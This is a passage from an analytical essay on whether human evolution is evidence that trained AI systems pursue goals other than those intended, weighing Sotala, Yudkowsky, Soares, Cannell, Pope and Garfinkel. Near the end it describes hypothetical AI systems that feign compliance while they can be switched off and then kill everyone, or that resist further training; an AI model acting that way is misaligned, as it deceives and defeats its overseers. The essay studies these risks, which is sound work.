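Average fitness will also rise. If the moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule again, about 84% of the next generation will get to breed, compared with 80% of the first. Yet the breeder cares only about colour. A breeder who preferred dark moths could reverse the rule, which would give the dark allele the higher fitness. In both cases, fitness measures how strongly the breeder favours an allele, but not what the breeder wants.

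Sotala points out that the equations stay the same if birds do the selecting. In England, dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened the cities, and light ones became common again as the air got cleaner. He describes this as evolution selecting for light wings, then dark, then light again. He thinks calling all of this "selection for fitness" makes it sound as though the same thing was favoured throughout.

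### Whether selected traits have a common target

A commenter on Sotala's post replied that something did stay the same, because selection kept favouring whichever colour helped moths survive, given birds' eyesight and the colour of the trees. The breeder, by contrast, starts with a preference for light wings and breeds the moths to suit it. The breeder would keep choosing light moths even if the shed filled with soot. In the wild, the favoured colour changes with the surroundings, but whatever helps a moth reproduce still spreads. On this view, "fitness" names what all the favoured traits have in common.

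The commenter compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Early in training, it might learn a trick that beats weak opponents and drop it once they can counter it, but it is still learning to win throughout. Sotala answered that evolution is more like a training process that rewards AlphaGo first for winning and then for losing. For example, some bacteria benefit from making a poison and its antidote while their rivals are vulnerable. Once only immune bacteria remain, selection favors those that stop making the poison, and then those that also stop making the antidote, until the poison becomes useful again.

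The commenter has the stronger argument. Making poison is more like a tactic than winning, and it is no accident that bacteria make it when it helps them reproduce. Calling fitness the criterion of selection also rules out some real alternatives, such as a trait spreading just because it makes animals happier or helps the species last.

A criterion is a target only if a process or a person can miss it. The moth breeder can fail to get lighter moths, perhaps because the light allele has a hidden defect. Selection cannot fail to favour the variants with the higher expected reproduction, because that is what "favour" means here. When drift spreads a less fit variant, chance has outweighed selection, which still favoured the fitter one. Fitness is also the expected result of having traits such as wings and eyesight in a given environment, rather than a further trait alongside them.

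AlphaGo's programmers also wrote down the rule for winning, and the training procedure uses that rule to score each game. Natural selection has no step that compares the bacteria with a record of fitness.

Sotala goes further and argues that we should expect minds to pursue whatever selection actually favoured. Whether this is true depends on how we describe what selection favoured. In one of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's examples, a frog snaps at flies and also at any small dark thing that moves past it. Snapping spread because it caught flies. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is still doing what selection favoured if that was snapping at dark specks, but not if it was catching flies. Sotala mostly describes the target as the trait itself, which makes it unsurprising that organisms still have it. Developers usually care more about the effect of what they train, so describing the target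 by its effect is at least as relevant to them.

In the discussion under his post, Sotala accepted a weaker form of the argument from evolution, that a system trained to do something in one setting may not do it in another. He rejected the stronger claim that humans have completely broken with what evolution optimized them for, because that claim assumes evolution consistently optimized them for one thing. If it did not, the variety of human aims needs no special explanation.

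### What "misaligned" presupposes

A system can be misaligned, or fail, only relative to some standard. When developers call an AI system misaligned, the standard is what they intended it to do. A river that changes course has not failed at anything unless someone built a canal to keep it in place. An objective also has to belong to someone, or at least be part of the process, as a loss function is in training.

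Biologists say that hearts fail, even though nobody designed them. Selected-effect theories of function explain why this makes sense. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory in 1984, in which a trait's function depends on what earlier copies of it did that led to more copies. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore their function, and a heart that can't pump is defective. The Sun's existence is not explained by its warming effect, so it would not be defective if it stopped warming the Earth.

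A trait can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan's well-known example is sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs, although almost none do. She also distinguishes a damaged trait from one working in abnormal conditions. The frog that swallows a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes or tongue, but its snapping has not performed its function. The same could be true of a taste for sugar in someone who eats too much ice cream.

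In this sense, an evolved motive can fail without evolution having a goal. It fails when it doesn't perform its own function, not when it fails to promote inclusive fitness in general. A defender of the objective premise could reply that every function ultimately contributes to reproduction. Hearts, for example, pump blood, which carries oxygen, which keeps the animal alive to breed. Functions often arise this way, but a childless person's heart is not defective if it pumps well.

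Such a standard is even harder to find for a whole person. Veit reports that philosophers of biology widely agree that selected-effect theories can justify talk of a trait's purpose, but says that describing something as an agent making choices needs further justification. Selected-effect theories apply to things that exist because of what earlier copies of them did, such as hearts and perhaps hunger. A person is a new combination of genes with many learned aims, and no earlier copies of that combination spread because of what they did.

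Adding up the functions of a person's traits doesn't produce a standard either, because functions can conflict. In the plants that make no pollen, the mitochondrial gene's function is to prevent the production of pollen, which other genes help to produce, and nothing in the theory determines which of these genes' functions the plant should serve. Fear may have the function of keeping a parent out of a burning house, and love the function of sending the parent in to save a child, but knowing both functions isn't enough to determine what the parent's aim ought to be.

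In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes about humans breaking alignment with an outer loss function. Literally, this means that people's motives no longer lead to the behaviour that would maximize their inclusive fitness. That could be true, and it could be relevant to AI, but it doesn't imply that people have failed to fulfil a purpose. Someone who chooses not to have children has not made a mistake unless the choice conflicts with something that person wants or ought to do, and calculating fitness can't show whether it does.

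## Whether human motives depart from what was selected

The mismatch premise holds that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. This could mean any of three things:

- People do not consciously try to spread their genes.
- People's motives are not the ones that natural selection favoured.
- People's behaviour now gives them much lower fitness than they could have had.

Any of these can be true without the others. A long-tailed tit that feeds its relatives' chicks knows nothing about fitness, but it is probably following an inclination that selection favoured, and its genes benefit. Someone who eats too much ice cream is also following a taste that selection favoured, but their genes don't benefit. Writers on both sides often give evidence for one of these claims and draw a conclusion about another.

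### Do people consciously seek fitness?

In 2022 Soares used imaginary offers to argue that humans are not fitness maximizers. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that better guides the person to safe places with plenty of food. In another, someone offers to kill a person and use the same atoms to build a machine that spreads that person's genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared only about fitness would accept both offers, but most people would find the second horrifying.

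Sperm donation provides evidence from real behaviour. In the discussion under Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, one commenter points out that some donors have hundreds of children and are special only in wanting them. Another puts the cost of a private donation at about $125, mostly for overnight shipping, with a 10% chance of pregnancy. At that rate, 20 donations would cost $2,500 and lead to about two pregnancies, roughly as many as an average woman's lifetime births, yet very few men do this.

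Rules may explain some of this reluctance. British clinics, for example, can use one donor's sperm to create at most ten families. But private donors can get around such limits. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, who had fathered at least 550 children, to stop donating. If many men wanted what Meijer apparently wanted, courts would see far more of these cases.

Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks when human motives evolved, so selection never favoured an urge to use them. This explains why men don't donate, but it also implies that they aren't trying to maximize their fitness. A man trying to do that would not need an inherited urge, because he could work out that donating would spread his genes.

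Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that some people do consciously aim at something like fitness. He mentions modern donors and the old nobility, who were concerned with bloodlines. The donors are a fair example, but the nobles are a weaker one, since a lord who left his whole estate to one son and sent the others into the Church was protecting a family name and its property, and may have had fewer grandchildren as a result.

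Hardly anyone consciously seeks fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would have expected this, and it is weak evidence about how well human motives promote fitness in practice.

### Low birth rates and fitness

Birth rates are the usual evidence that human motives now serve fitness badly. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts world fertility at 2.2 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s. In 55% of countries and areas, home to more than two thirds of the world's people, the rate is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's figures miss some recent declines. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19, below their replacement level estimate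 of 2.20. They acknowledge that the difference is small and subject to measurement error.

Fitness is relative, so a low birth rate does not by itself show low fitness. If every woman in a country has one child, the population will shrink quickly, but no woman is less fit than her neighbours. To show that people's behaviour lowers their fitness, we have to compare what they do with what they could have done instead.

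Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested in 2012 whether parents with small families end up with more grandchildren because they can give each child more education and money. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of all their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, and some of the advantage passed to later generations, but people who had fewer children also had fewer descendants. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found in 1995 that, among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, those with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

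If people wanted as many descendants as possible, they would spend extra income on having more children. Poor countries instead tend to have higher birth rates than rich ones, although this pattern has weakened. Qazinform reports 2025 rates of 0.87 births per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, well below those of many richer countries.

Within a country, the pattern can reverse. Martin Kolk (2022) studied the incomes that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 had accumulated from age 20 to 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women, the relationship was negative in the earliest cohorts but positive in later ones. Income could be linked to larger families for many reasons, so David Cesarini and colleagues (2023) studied Swedish lottery players, because the size of a win depends on luck. Larger wins made men more likely to marry, less likely to divorce and likely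 to have more children, but had no clear effect on women's fertility.

These results suggest that money still helps men find partners and have children, as it probably did in many earlier societies. But the high-income Swedes mostly had two to four children, though they could have afforded many more.

Contraception allows people to have sex without having children, but the United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they would like. In a UN Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, described in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, nearly one in five expected to have no children or fewer than they wanted. Most people's ideal was two or three. Even if everyone had as many children as they wanted, most people would still have far fewer than they could.

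### Infanticide and forager families

Sotala accepts that birth rates have fallen but denies that people's motives have changed. Yudkowsky lists contraception among the recent technologies that separated human behaviour from fitness. Sotala answers that people could always limit the size of their families, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family.

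Sotala infers that sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children, so selection must also have favoured wanting to have children and protect them. On his account, people weigh these desires against others, and the balance depends on their circumstances. Children are a burden to foragers, who have to carry them, but they help farmers, who can put them to work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern people to the habits of foragers. If he is right, our evolved motives lead to small families when people are wealthy.

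But deliberately limiting births can increase fitness. Suppose a forager mother gives birth while her older child still needs to be carried. If she tries to raise both, each has a 40% chance of surviving, so on average 0.8 children survive. If she abandons the newborn, the older child's chance rises to 85%. Infanticide then leaves her with slightly more surviving children on average, and she may be able to have another later. The smaller families in Uppsala had no such benefit.

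A commenter also objects that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a demanding and dangerous pregnancy. Another points out that forager societies did not have the below-replacement fertility now common in industrial ones. In 1993, Gillian Bentley and colleagues compared 57 traditional societies and found an average of 5.6 births per woman among foragers and 6.6 among intensive farmers. A return from farming to foraging habits would therefore account for a drop of about one birth per woman, much less than the actual decline.

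Counting surviving children instead of births makes the gap smaller. Nearly half of the children in known forager societies died before adulthood, so 5.6 births would leave about three adults. Most children now survive, so a woman who wants three adult children needs only about three births. That is close to the two or three children many people say they want, which offers some support for Sotala's view. But it does not explain why more than one in ten countries have fertility rates below 1.4.

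Sotala could reply that people in those countries put more weight on other things they evolved to want. But this reply would fit any birth rate, just as the second explanation of the bluebird experiment made both results fit the theory. To test it, we would need to know in advance how selection shaped the balance between wanting children and wanting, say, comfort or status.

Sotala's claim about the desires themselves is more convincing. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them. He also argues that computer games satisfy old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence. The commenter who defended fitness as a common target agreed that people still have the drives that selection favoured. In that commenter's view, the argument about AI requires only that old drives lead to something different in a new environment, not that new drives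 appear. Sotala accepts this weaker form of the argument.

### Is the size of the human population a success for evolution?

Cannell goes further and claims that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. He takes evolution's measure of success to be roughly the number of copies of the genes that define humans, and says that we score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He compares extinction to the disaster that people fear from AI. He argues that if intelligence commonly broke the connection between behaviour and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped having children, but we have found none.

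Critics of Cannell's post object that selection favours variants that become more common relative to others in the same population, not a large total number of genes. One critic imagines a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Like defection in the earlier example, it will spread even if it drives the species to extinction.

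A growing population is poor evidence that its members' motives serve their fitness. The number of people rose from about 1 billion in 1800 to over 8 billion today, mainly because more children survived. This increased the number of copies of nearly every human gene variant. We cannot infer from this growth whether people who wanted larger families were becoming more common relative to people who wanted smaller ones, and we could not infer it from a decline either. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates an 80% chance that the population will peak this century.

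One commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle exceed humans by this measure. But cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, and their numbers are not evidence that a cow's desires are well suited to spreading its genes in the wild.

Cannell answered that selection acts on species as well as on genes, because species also compete and leave descendants. This is possible, but his opponent replied that nearly all the selection that shapes organisms happens within species. Any process would look successful if we chose an extreme result after the fact and called it the target.

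Cannell also said that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. He objected to comparing people with the highest fitness they could achieve, since the world's richest people own less than 1% of its wealth and nobody calls them failures at being rich. This is his best argument. If "failure" means extinction, human intelligence has not led to it so far, and the strong reading of the argument about AI depends on a large and dangerous difference. However, humans can avoid extinction as long as enough people have children, even if most people's behaviour differs greatly from what would spread their genes.

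### Present-day selection on fertility

Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) compared the DNA of 6,758 unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the differences in how many children the women had and about 15% of the differences in their age when they first gave birth.

Individual genetic variants have tiny effects. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) studied almost 800,000 people of European ancestry and identified 43 places in the genome linked to how many children people had or whether they had any. Some of these affect puberty, sex hormones or the timing of menopause, so they may have little to do with motives.

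Other researchers have looked for trends in polygenic scores. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that Icelanders with higher scores for education had fewer children and had them later. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. Since the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, Kong and colleagues think the full decline could be two to three times faster. Jonathan Beauchamp (2016) estimated that selection among Americans born between 1931 and 1953 reduced education by about 1.5 months per generation, much less than the increase in schooling over the same period.

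As with the trends in ancient DNA, selection may be acting on some other effect of these variants and not on education itself. Families also pass on money and habits, not just genes. David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui (2022) found that in Britain, selection on many such scores was stronger among people with less education and lower incomes. This suggests the link between a variant and how many children its carriers have depends on economic conditions, which can change within a generation.

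Fisher's theorem gives a rough idea of how fast selection could raise fertility. Suppose women have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The variance in relative fitness is then (1.3 / 2)², or about 0.42. If 10% of that is additive genetic variance, selection alone would raise fertility by about 4% per generation, or 0.08 of a child. World fertility has fallen by almost three births per woman since the 1960s, in little more than two generations. The theorem leaves out changes in the environment, so the genetic change may not show up in birth rates.

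Selection still acts on human reproduction and may eventually favour people with a stronger desire for children, but it is currently much slower than the cultural and economic changes that reduce birth rates. This lag supports the claim that many people's behaviour now gives them lower fitness than they could have had, though it does not show whether selection favoured their motives in the past.

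### What evolutionary psychology can establish

We need to know which motives selection favoured before we can compare them with present ones. The philosopher David Buller, in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*, argues that the best-known evolutionary psychologists claim to know far more about this than they do. They usually identify a problem that our ancestors faced, propose a mental mechanism that would solve it, and test for the mechanism in living people.

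Buller thinks the method often fails at the start. Our ancestors had to attract mates, but so do bowerbirds, which build decorated structures, and hangingflies, which offer prey. We can't infer from such a general description which desires humans evolved. To be more precise, we would need to know about our ancestors' social lives, which left few traces. Living foragers are a limited guide because they differ so much from one another.

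Comparing species helps less than usual with distinctively human traits. Our closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, have no language to compare with ours, and every other species in the human line since our split from them is extinct. Biologists worked out why the sickle-cell allele spread by comparing populations that have it with populations that don't, but they can't do this for a trait that everyone has.

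Buller's main example of weak evidence concerns jealousy. David Buss, a leading evolutionary psychologist, argues that men evolved to be more upset by sexual infidelity because they risked raising another man's child, and that women evolved to be more upset by emotional infidelity because they risked losing a partner's support. More men than women choose sexual infidelity in questionnaires about which kind would distress them more.

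Buller proposes that men and women have the same capacity for jealousy, which responds to whatever seems to threaten the relationship. Both sexes tend to believe that men are more likely to have sex without emotional involvement, so a woman's affair looks more threatening than a man's. This would also explain why only about a quarter of German men find sexual infidelity worse than emotional infidelity, and why gay men are even less likely to do so than heterosexual women.

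Defenders reply that the sex difference does not depend on forced choices. Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2012) combined studies that asked people to rate their distress on a scale, and found a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the predicted direction. This result answers one criticism of the evidence, but Buller's explanation also predicts a difference.

Jaime Confer, Buss and colleagues (2010) also reply that we know some important facts about the past. For example, women became pregnant and men didn't, so only men could be uncertain whether a child was theirs. Confer and colleagues add that evolutionary hypotheses can fail. According to one, genes for male homosexuality spread because gay men helped their relatives raise children, but researchers found that gay men gave their relatives no more help than other men did. This is a good answer to the charge that the field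 cannot test its ideas, but confirming a prediction about living people still falls short of showing why a trait evolved.

Narvaez, Moore and colleagues, in *Evolving Evolutionary Psychology* (2021), criticize the same school, which they call narrow evolutionary psychology. They accept that it has produced much research but reject its assumption that genes specify mental traits in advance and the environment only triggers or adjusts them. Genes, nutrition and social experience affect one another throughout development, so in their view nobody can divide a trait into an inherited design and an outside influence. They also object that the school looks for adaptive functions while most biologists accept several causes of evolution.

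Their point about development matters for the mismatch premise because, if a desire depends on how people grow up, modern people may have different desires from their ancestors even with the same genes. Any mismatch would then come partly from motives that changed with upbringing, and not only from old motives operating in a new world. But the objection doesn't rule out adaptation, since selection can favour a way of developing that reliably produces hunger or attachment to children, even if no gene contains a plan for either.

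Some knowledge of past selection is also less doubtful than the rest. Buller himself cites the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that are older than our species. Fear, rage, lust and what Panksepp called seeking evolved before the first mammals, while care, panic and play date from early primates. Other animals have versions of these systems, which biologists can compare with ours. Buller also argues that lust and the attachment between couples evolved separately, and that people feel torn because nothing combines the two into a single strategy. If so, humans may never have evolved a method of weighing all their desires, in which case modern people could neither have kept one, as Sotala suggests, nor lost it.

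### Music as a possible spandrel

Some human motives may have no selected function. People in every known society make music, and many spend hours a day listening to it. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who explains much of the mind by adaptation, called music "auditory cheesecake" in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He thinks it stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, separating one sound from another and recognizing emotional cries, which would make the love of music a spandrel.

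Samuel Mehr and colleagues (2021) disagree. They argue that singing to a baby began as an honest signal of attention, because a parent heard singing softly must be close by and can't be busy with something that needs silence. Babies who found the signal soothing and parents who gave it would both have benefited. They suggest that group music evolved separately, to show rivals that a group was large and well coordinated. Constance Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) found support for the first idea when they played songs in unfamiliar languages to American babies. Lullabies relaxed the babies more than other songs did.

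The experiment shows that lullabies have features that calm babies across cultures. But gentle speech also calms babies, so songs could calm them through a response that evolved for voices in general. Music's presence in every society isn't proof that music is an adaptation either, because a byproduct of universal abilities would also be universal.

Whether music can provide evidence of mismatch depends on which account is right. If Mehr and colleagues are right, a recorded lullaby that soothes a baby in an empty room is like ice cream, because it satisfies an evolved response without providing the benefit that led selection to favour that response. If Pinker is right, selection never favoured the love of music. Someone who gives up having children to become a musician may then have much lower fitness, but their love of music has not failed to serve an evolved function. The same doubt applies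 to the enjoyment of scenery in Soares's imaginary offer. Refusing the offer shows that people value something other than fitness, wherever the enjoyment came from, but it is evidence that a selected motive no longer serves its function only if selection favoured that enjoyment.

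## The argument restated without an evolutionary objective

Someone who gives up having children to become a musician has not let evolution down, because evolution wanted nothing from them. The argument about AI can accept this. It began with the premise that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness, but a version that gives evolution no goal is also possible:

1. To the extent that natural selection shaped our motives, it did so through the effects those motives had in past conditions.
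2. Several different motives would have had much the same effects in those conditions.
3. So past selection does not settle what the resulting minds will pursue in new conditions.
4. Training likewise adjusts a network according to its scores in the training situations, and several different goals could produce the same scores.
5. So good scores in training do not settle what an AI system will pursue elsewhere.

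Suppose an animal faces ten kinds of situation, with two possible acts in each, and selection has removed every animal that ever chose the worse act. If three new kinds of situation then arise, also with two possible acts each, there are 2³ = 8 ways to behave in them, and a perfect record in the old situations is compatible with all eight. Real animals don't have a separate rule for every situation, because a motive such as hunger also guides behavior in new ones. But motives that produce the same behavior in old situations can produce different behavior in new ones. For example, a frog that wants flies and a frog that wants small dark specks will both catch flies, but they will behave differently when someone throws them a lead pellet.

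### Testing the new version against the biology

None of the five steps depends on selection maximizing anything. In the earlier example of cooperators and defectors, selection drove the average number of offspring as low as it could go. Defection still spread because of its effects on the animals that practised it, which is all step 1 requires. Motives such as generosity, whose effects depend on what other people want, also fit the argument, because other people are part of the conditions.

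Byproducts fall outside step 1 but make step 3 more plausible. If Pinker is right about music, someone who knew only which effects selection had favoured could not have predicted that people would spend hours a day listening to it. Drift can also settle a choice either way when the choice hardly affects reproduction. If this is true of two of the ten old situations, the number of ways the animal might behave across all 13 situations rises from 8 to 32.

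Developmental constraint is less straightforward because it removes possible motives. If development could produce only one motive that led our ancestors to food, selection and development together would have determined what we want to eat. But development may be unable to produce the motive with the best effects, and one with only roughly the right effects may spread instead. Someone who knows what selection favoured, but not what development could produce, therefore has to allow for more possible motives.

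Even Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's attack on Darwinism helps this argument. Sober and others replied that when two traits always occur together, only one of them may have caused the animals to survive. That is a good defence of the theory of natural selection, but it does not show what the survivors want. For example, frogs succeeded because they caught flies, but they may still be trying to catch dark specks.

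These criticisms weaken the strong reading much more. On that reading, the human case shows that we should expect a large and dangerous difference by default. The evidence that the difference would be large was the distance between what humans want and what evolution optimized them for. If some motives are byproducts, others are due to chance, and a desire for fitness itself never developed for selection to act on, then fitness was not a target that humans missed, and there is no such distance. Biologists could still ask how much less a particular motive, such as the taste for sugar, helps people reproduce than it once did. But they would have to ask this about each motive separately, and the change might be large for some and small for others.

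In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he thinks this does not improve the situation. Even if evolution had wanted us to stick to our genes, we wouldn't particularly care, and he expects an AI system to be just as indifferent to what people want. He is right that a mind's motives don't depend on whether the process that produced it had a goal. But developers do have goals, so a system that pursues something else can fail them in a way that humans cannot fail evolution.

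Soares separates two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not maximize fitness. The second, which is more disputed, is that the future would not be very good if an AI system's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. His main reason is that two similar goals can lead to very different actions once an agent is powerful enough to pursue either to an extreme. This may be true, but it is a general claim about optimization, and humans provide little evidence for it because they are only one species and have not reached such extremes.

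### Whether the weak reading is enough

Sotala's alternative title for his post on fitness and selection is *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that people have kept the many competing desires that selection favoured, so an AI system trained for one constant purpose should keep to it even more reliably. The restated argument gives a reason to doubt this. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the reward for reaching the door never changed, but an agent that wanted doors and one that wanted red things would both have earned it.

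The commenter leogao, who had defended fitness as a common target, agreed with most of what Sotala said about evolution but did not see why it affected the argument about AI. Sotala replied that he accepted a weak version of the argument, that developers who train a system to pursue a goal in one context have no particular reason to expect it to pursue the same goal in a very different one. He rejected a strong version, that they should expect its behaviour to become practically unrecognizable, because it assumes that evolution consistently optimized for one thing.

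In leogao's view, the weak version is the only argument needed, even for a sharp left turn. Some drives specify behaviour so closely that, like the drive to breathe, they are hard to tell apart from the behaviour itself. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, specify almost nothing, so people have to work out how to act on them, and the answer can change completely when the facts change. For most of history, nobody could help to eradicate a disease. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people learned how diseases work, mass-produced microscopic biological products, set up international bodies and eradicated smallpox. They did this with the drives they already had, though an observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a new one.

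The AI system in leogao's example has a constant drive to make tiny metallic squiggles. It keeps people happy while they can switch it off. Once they can't, it kills everyone and makes squiggles.

Sotala doubts that the end of smallpox was a sharp left turn. He argues that if people in the distant past had heard a story about magic that destroyed diseases forever, they would have understood why anyone would want it, and those who had lost relatives to the disease might have cheered. He concludes that if an AI system extended its drives to new situations in this way, we would generally still be happy with the result.

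That conclusion does not follow. People in the past would have approved of the end of smallpox because they feared disease too. Their approval suggests that those who share a drive can recognize what it leads to, but developers may not share the drives of the systems they train. A closer comparison would be with a breeder who had selected humans for the breeder's own purpose and might not welcome the end of smallpox.

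But leogao's reply does not establish the strong reading, because it shows only that an unchanged drive can lead to very different acts, not that it usually will or that those acts will be harmful. The eradication of smallpox, for example, did enormous good. To show that the squiggles are likely, we would need evidence that training tends to produce drives of that kind, and human drives don't provide it. The weak version is enough to show that developers can't assume good behaviour in new situations, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour will be bad.

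### What the human case adds

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked in an online note whether humans caring about things besides their genes gives us any additional reason for concern about AI. He imagined the opposite finding, that selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. Selection changes genes and training changes weights, so this would suggest that training tends to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their weights. Such systems would have obvious reasons to behave badly, for example by resisting further training. If that finding would be more worrying than the actual one, it seems backwards to treat the actual one as a reason to worry more. Garfinkel added that this argument felt a little sophistic and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

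The puzzle depends on comparing genes with weights. Writers who use the argument from evolution usually compare fitness with the training objective instead. On that comparison, humans who pursued fitness would correspond to AI systems that pursue what developers trained them for. That would be good news if the developers had chosen the objective well. The same fact about humans can therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending on which parts of the two processes we match up, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

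Garfinkel's question is still a good one without the puzzle. A reply to his note describes training as requiring certain behaviour in certain situations, which leaves behaviour in very different situations open. Anyone who accepts this already has a reason for concern, and the replier thinks the example of evolution then hardly matters. The example might still help against someone who believes that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the one the developers intended, since humans would be a counterexample. But it is an imperfect one, because a mind that wanted fitness may never have arisen for selection to favour.

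A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) took a similar view, though the post itself accepts only the weak reading. The commenter objected to calling anything "the evolution argument", because in their view the real argument makes no reference to evolution. When developers adjust a very complicated system until its loss is low, they can't tell from the low loss how the system achieves it, so they can't infer much about how it will behave outside training unless they study it further. The commenter saw evolution as one piece of evidence for this, and perhaps the central example, but not as an argument in itself.

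I would be a mistake, then, to treat steps 1 to 3 as the foundation for steps 4 and 5.

Step 4 has to be supported by facts about training. Evidence that evolution is very different from training weakens the evolutionary illustration but does not affect step 4.

### How much one case can support

Suppose, generously, that human evolution and AI training are two draws from the same pool of processes, and that in some unknown fraction of them the resulting minds depart badly from what the process selected. If we initially treat every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected fraction is one half. One bad case raises the expected fraction to two thirds, but leaves a one in four chance that the true fraction is below one half. Ten bad cases out of ten would cut that chance to about 1 in 2,000.

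It is doubtful that human evolution and AI development belong in the same pool of cases. Garfinkel calls human evolution "a single datapoint" that differs from AI development in many important ways. By contrast, Garfinkel notes, the evidence about climate change includes models with some record of validity and the effects of past changes in temperature. Counting each human motive as a separate case would add little evidence. Our motives evolved in one lineage and were exposed to the same new technologies at about the same time, so they may be evidence of only one event.

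Other animals would provide a larger sample. *Biomimetic alignment* takes the relationship between animals' genes and their nervous systems as its model for aligning AI systems with people. But living species are a biased sample, because species whose behaviour led to too little reproduction are extinct. Cannell points out that nobody has found the ruins of failed intelligent species, but this removes the bias only if there were other intelligent species that could have failed.

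In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky relies on humans because no other species developed general intelligence. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves him with one case that resembles a future AI system in ability instead of many that don't. The other animals also suggest that a mismatch doesn't require intelligence. A frog can swallow pellets without abstract thought if someone changes its surroundings. Intelligence may matter mainly because it let humans change their own surroundings so much.

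*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument to estimating the casualties of a war. Before a war starts, past wars are a reasonable guide. Once it has started, almost any direct evidence about it, even poor evidence, is more useful. The post argues that we now have direct evidence of how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, so the broad analogy to evolution, which may have been useful in 2005, no longer is.

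Pope goes further and argues that the human case provides no evidence that AI will undergo a sharp left turn, because the human one happened for reasons specific to evolution. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases, since we could dismiss any case if we understood its mechanism and that mechanism did not apply directly to AI. The objection succeeds against "no evidence", because explaining one sharp left turn does not rule out others. But if we understand the cause and don't expect it to recur in training, the human case should make us only slightly more worried, and the strong reading needs much stronger evidence than that.

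One could also argue that the analogy deserves some weight because it works elsewhere. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists basic facts that the analogy predicts. For example, species can adapt so closely to one niche that they do badly outside it, much as a model can fit its training data too closely. These resemblances make the analogy more credible on questions where we know little else, but they concern a system's performance rather than its goals.

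The human case also does not show how large a departure to expect. A commenter under Sotala's post argues that men who could donate sperm but don't are forgoing a fitness gain of more than 10,000%. A donor with 300 children, for instance, has 150 times as many as a father of two. Sotala finds that most of these same men still want the things their ancestors wanted, while Cannell counts more than 8 billion people and calls human evolution a success. The three use different standards, and without an evolutionary objective there is no basis for calling one of them the right one.

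Garfinkel suggested studying what happened to particular motives instead. He noted that, on high estimates, our ancestors committed about one killing for every four people, but those who killed at random often died for it or became outcasts. Most people now find it very hard to kill anyone. But this aversion can give way when the incentives are strong, a small minority of people barely have it, and it is weaker for methods unlike those our ancestors knew, such as a drone strike instead of a rock. This is much better than the strong reading would predict, though not good enough for a developer to rely on. Garfinkel gave it a B− as evidence about whether rewarding non-violent behaviour would produce AI systems that don't murder people. The reply to his note called it only a tiny bit reassuring, unless developers train AI systems in the same sorts of situations that our ancestors faced.

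## How training a neural network differs from natural selection

The similarity premise is most important for the strong reading, which requires that whatever caused the human mismatch also operates in AI training. Any difference between the two processes could therefore matter.

| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome, which builds a brain that then learns | The network's own weights |
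| How it changes | Mutation and unequal reproduction | The algorithm calculates a slope for every weight |
| The standard | Nobody wrote one down | A loss or reward that people choose |
| How stable the standard is | The favoured traits change with the surroundings | Constant within a stage of training, but developers change it between stages |

### A genome that builds a learning brain

Natural selection affects brains only through genes. It changes how common gene variants are, the genes guide the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns for decades. When the person dies, everything the brain learned is lost, except what other people picked up. Pope describes this as two processes, one inside the other. By his rough estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step.

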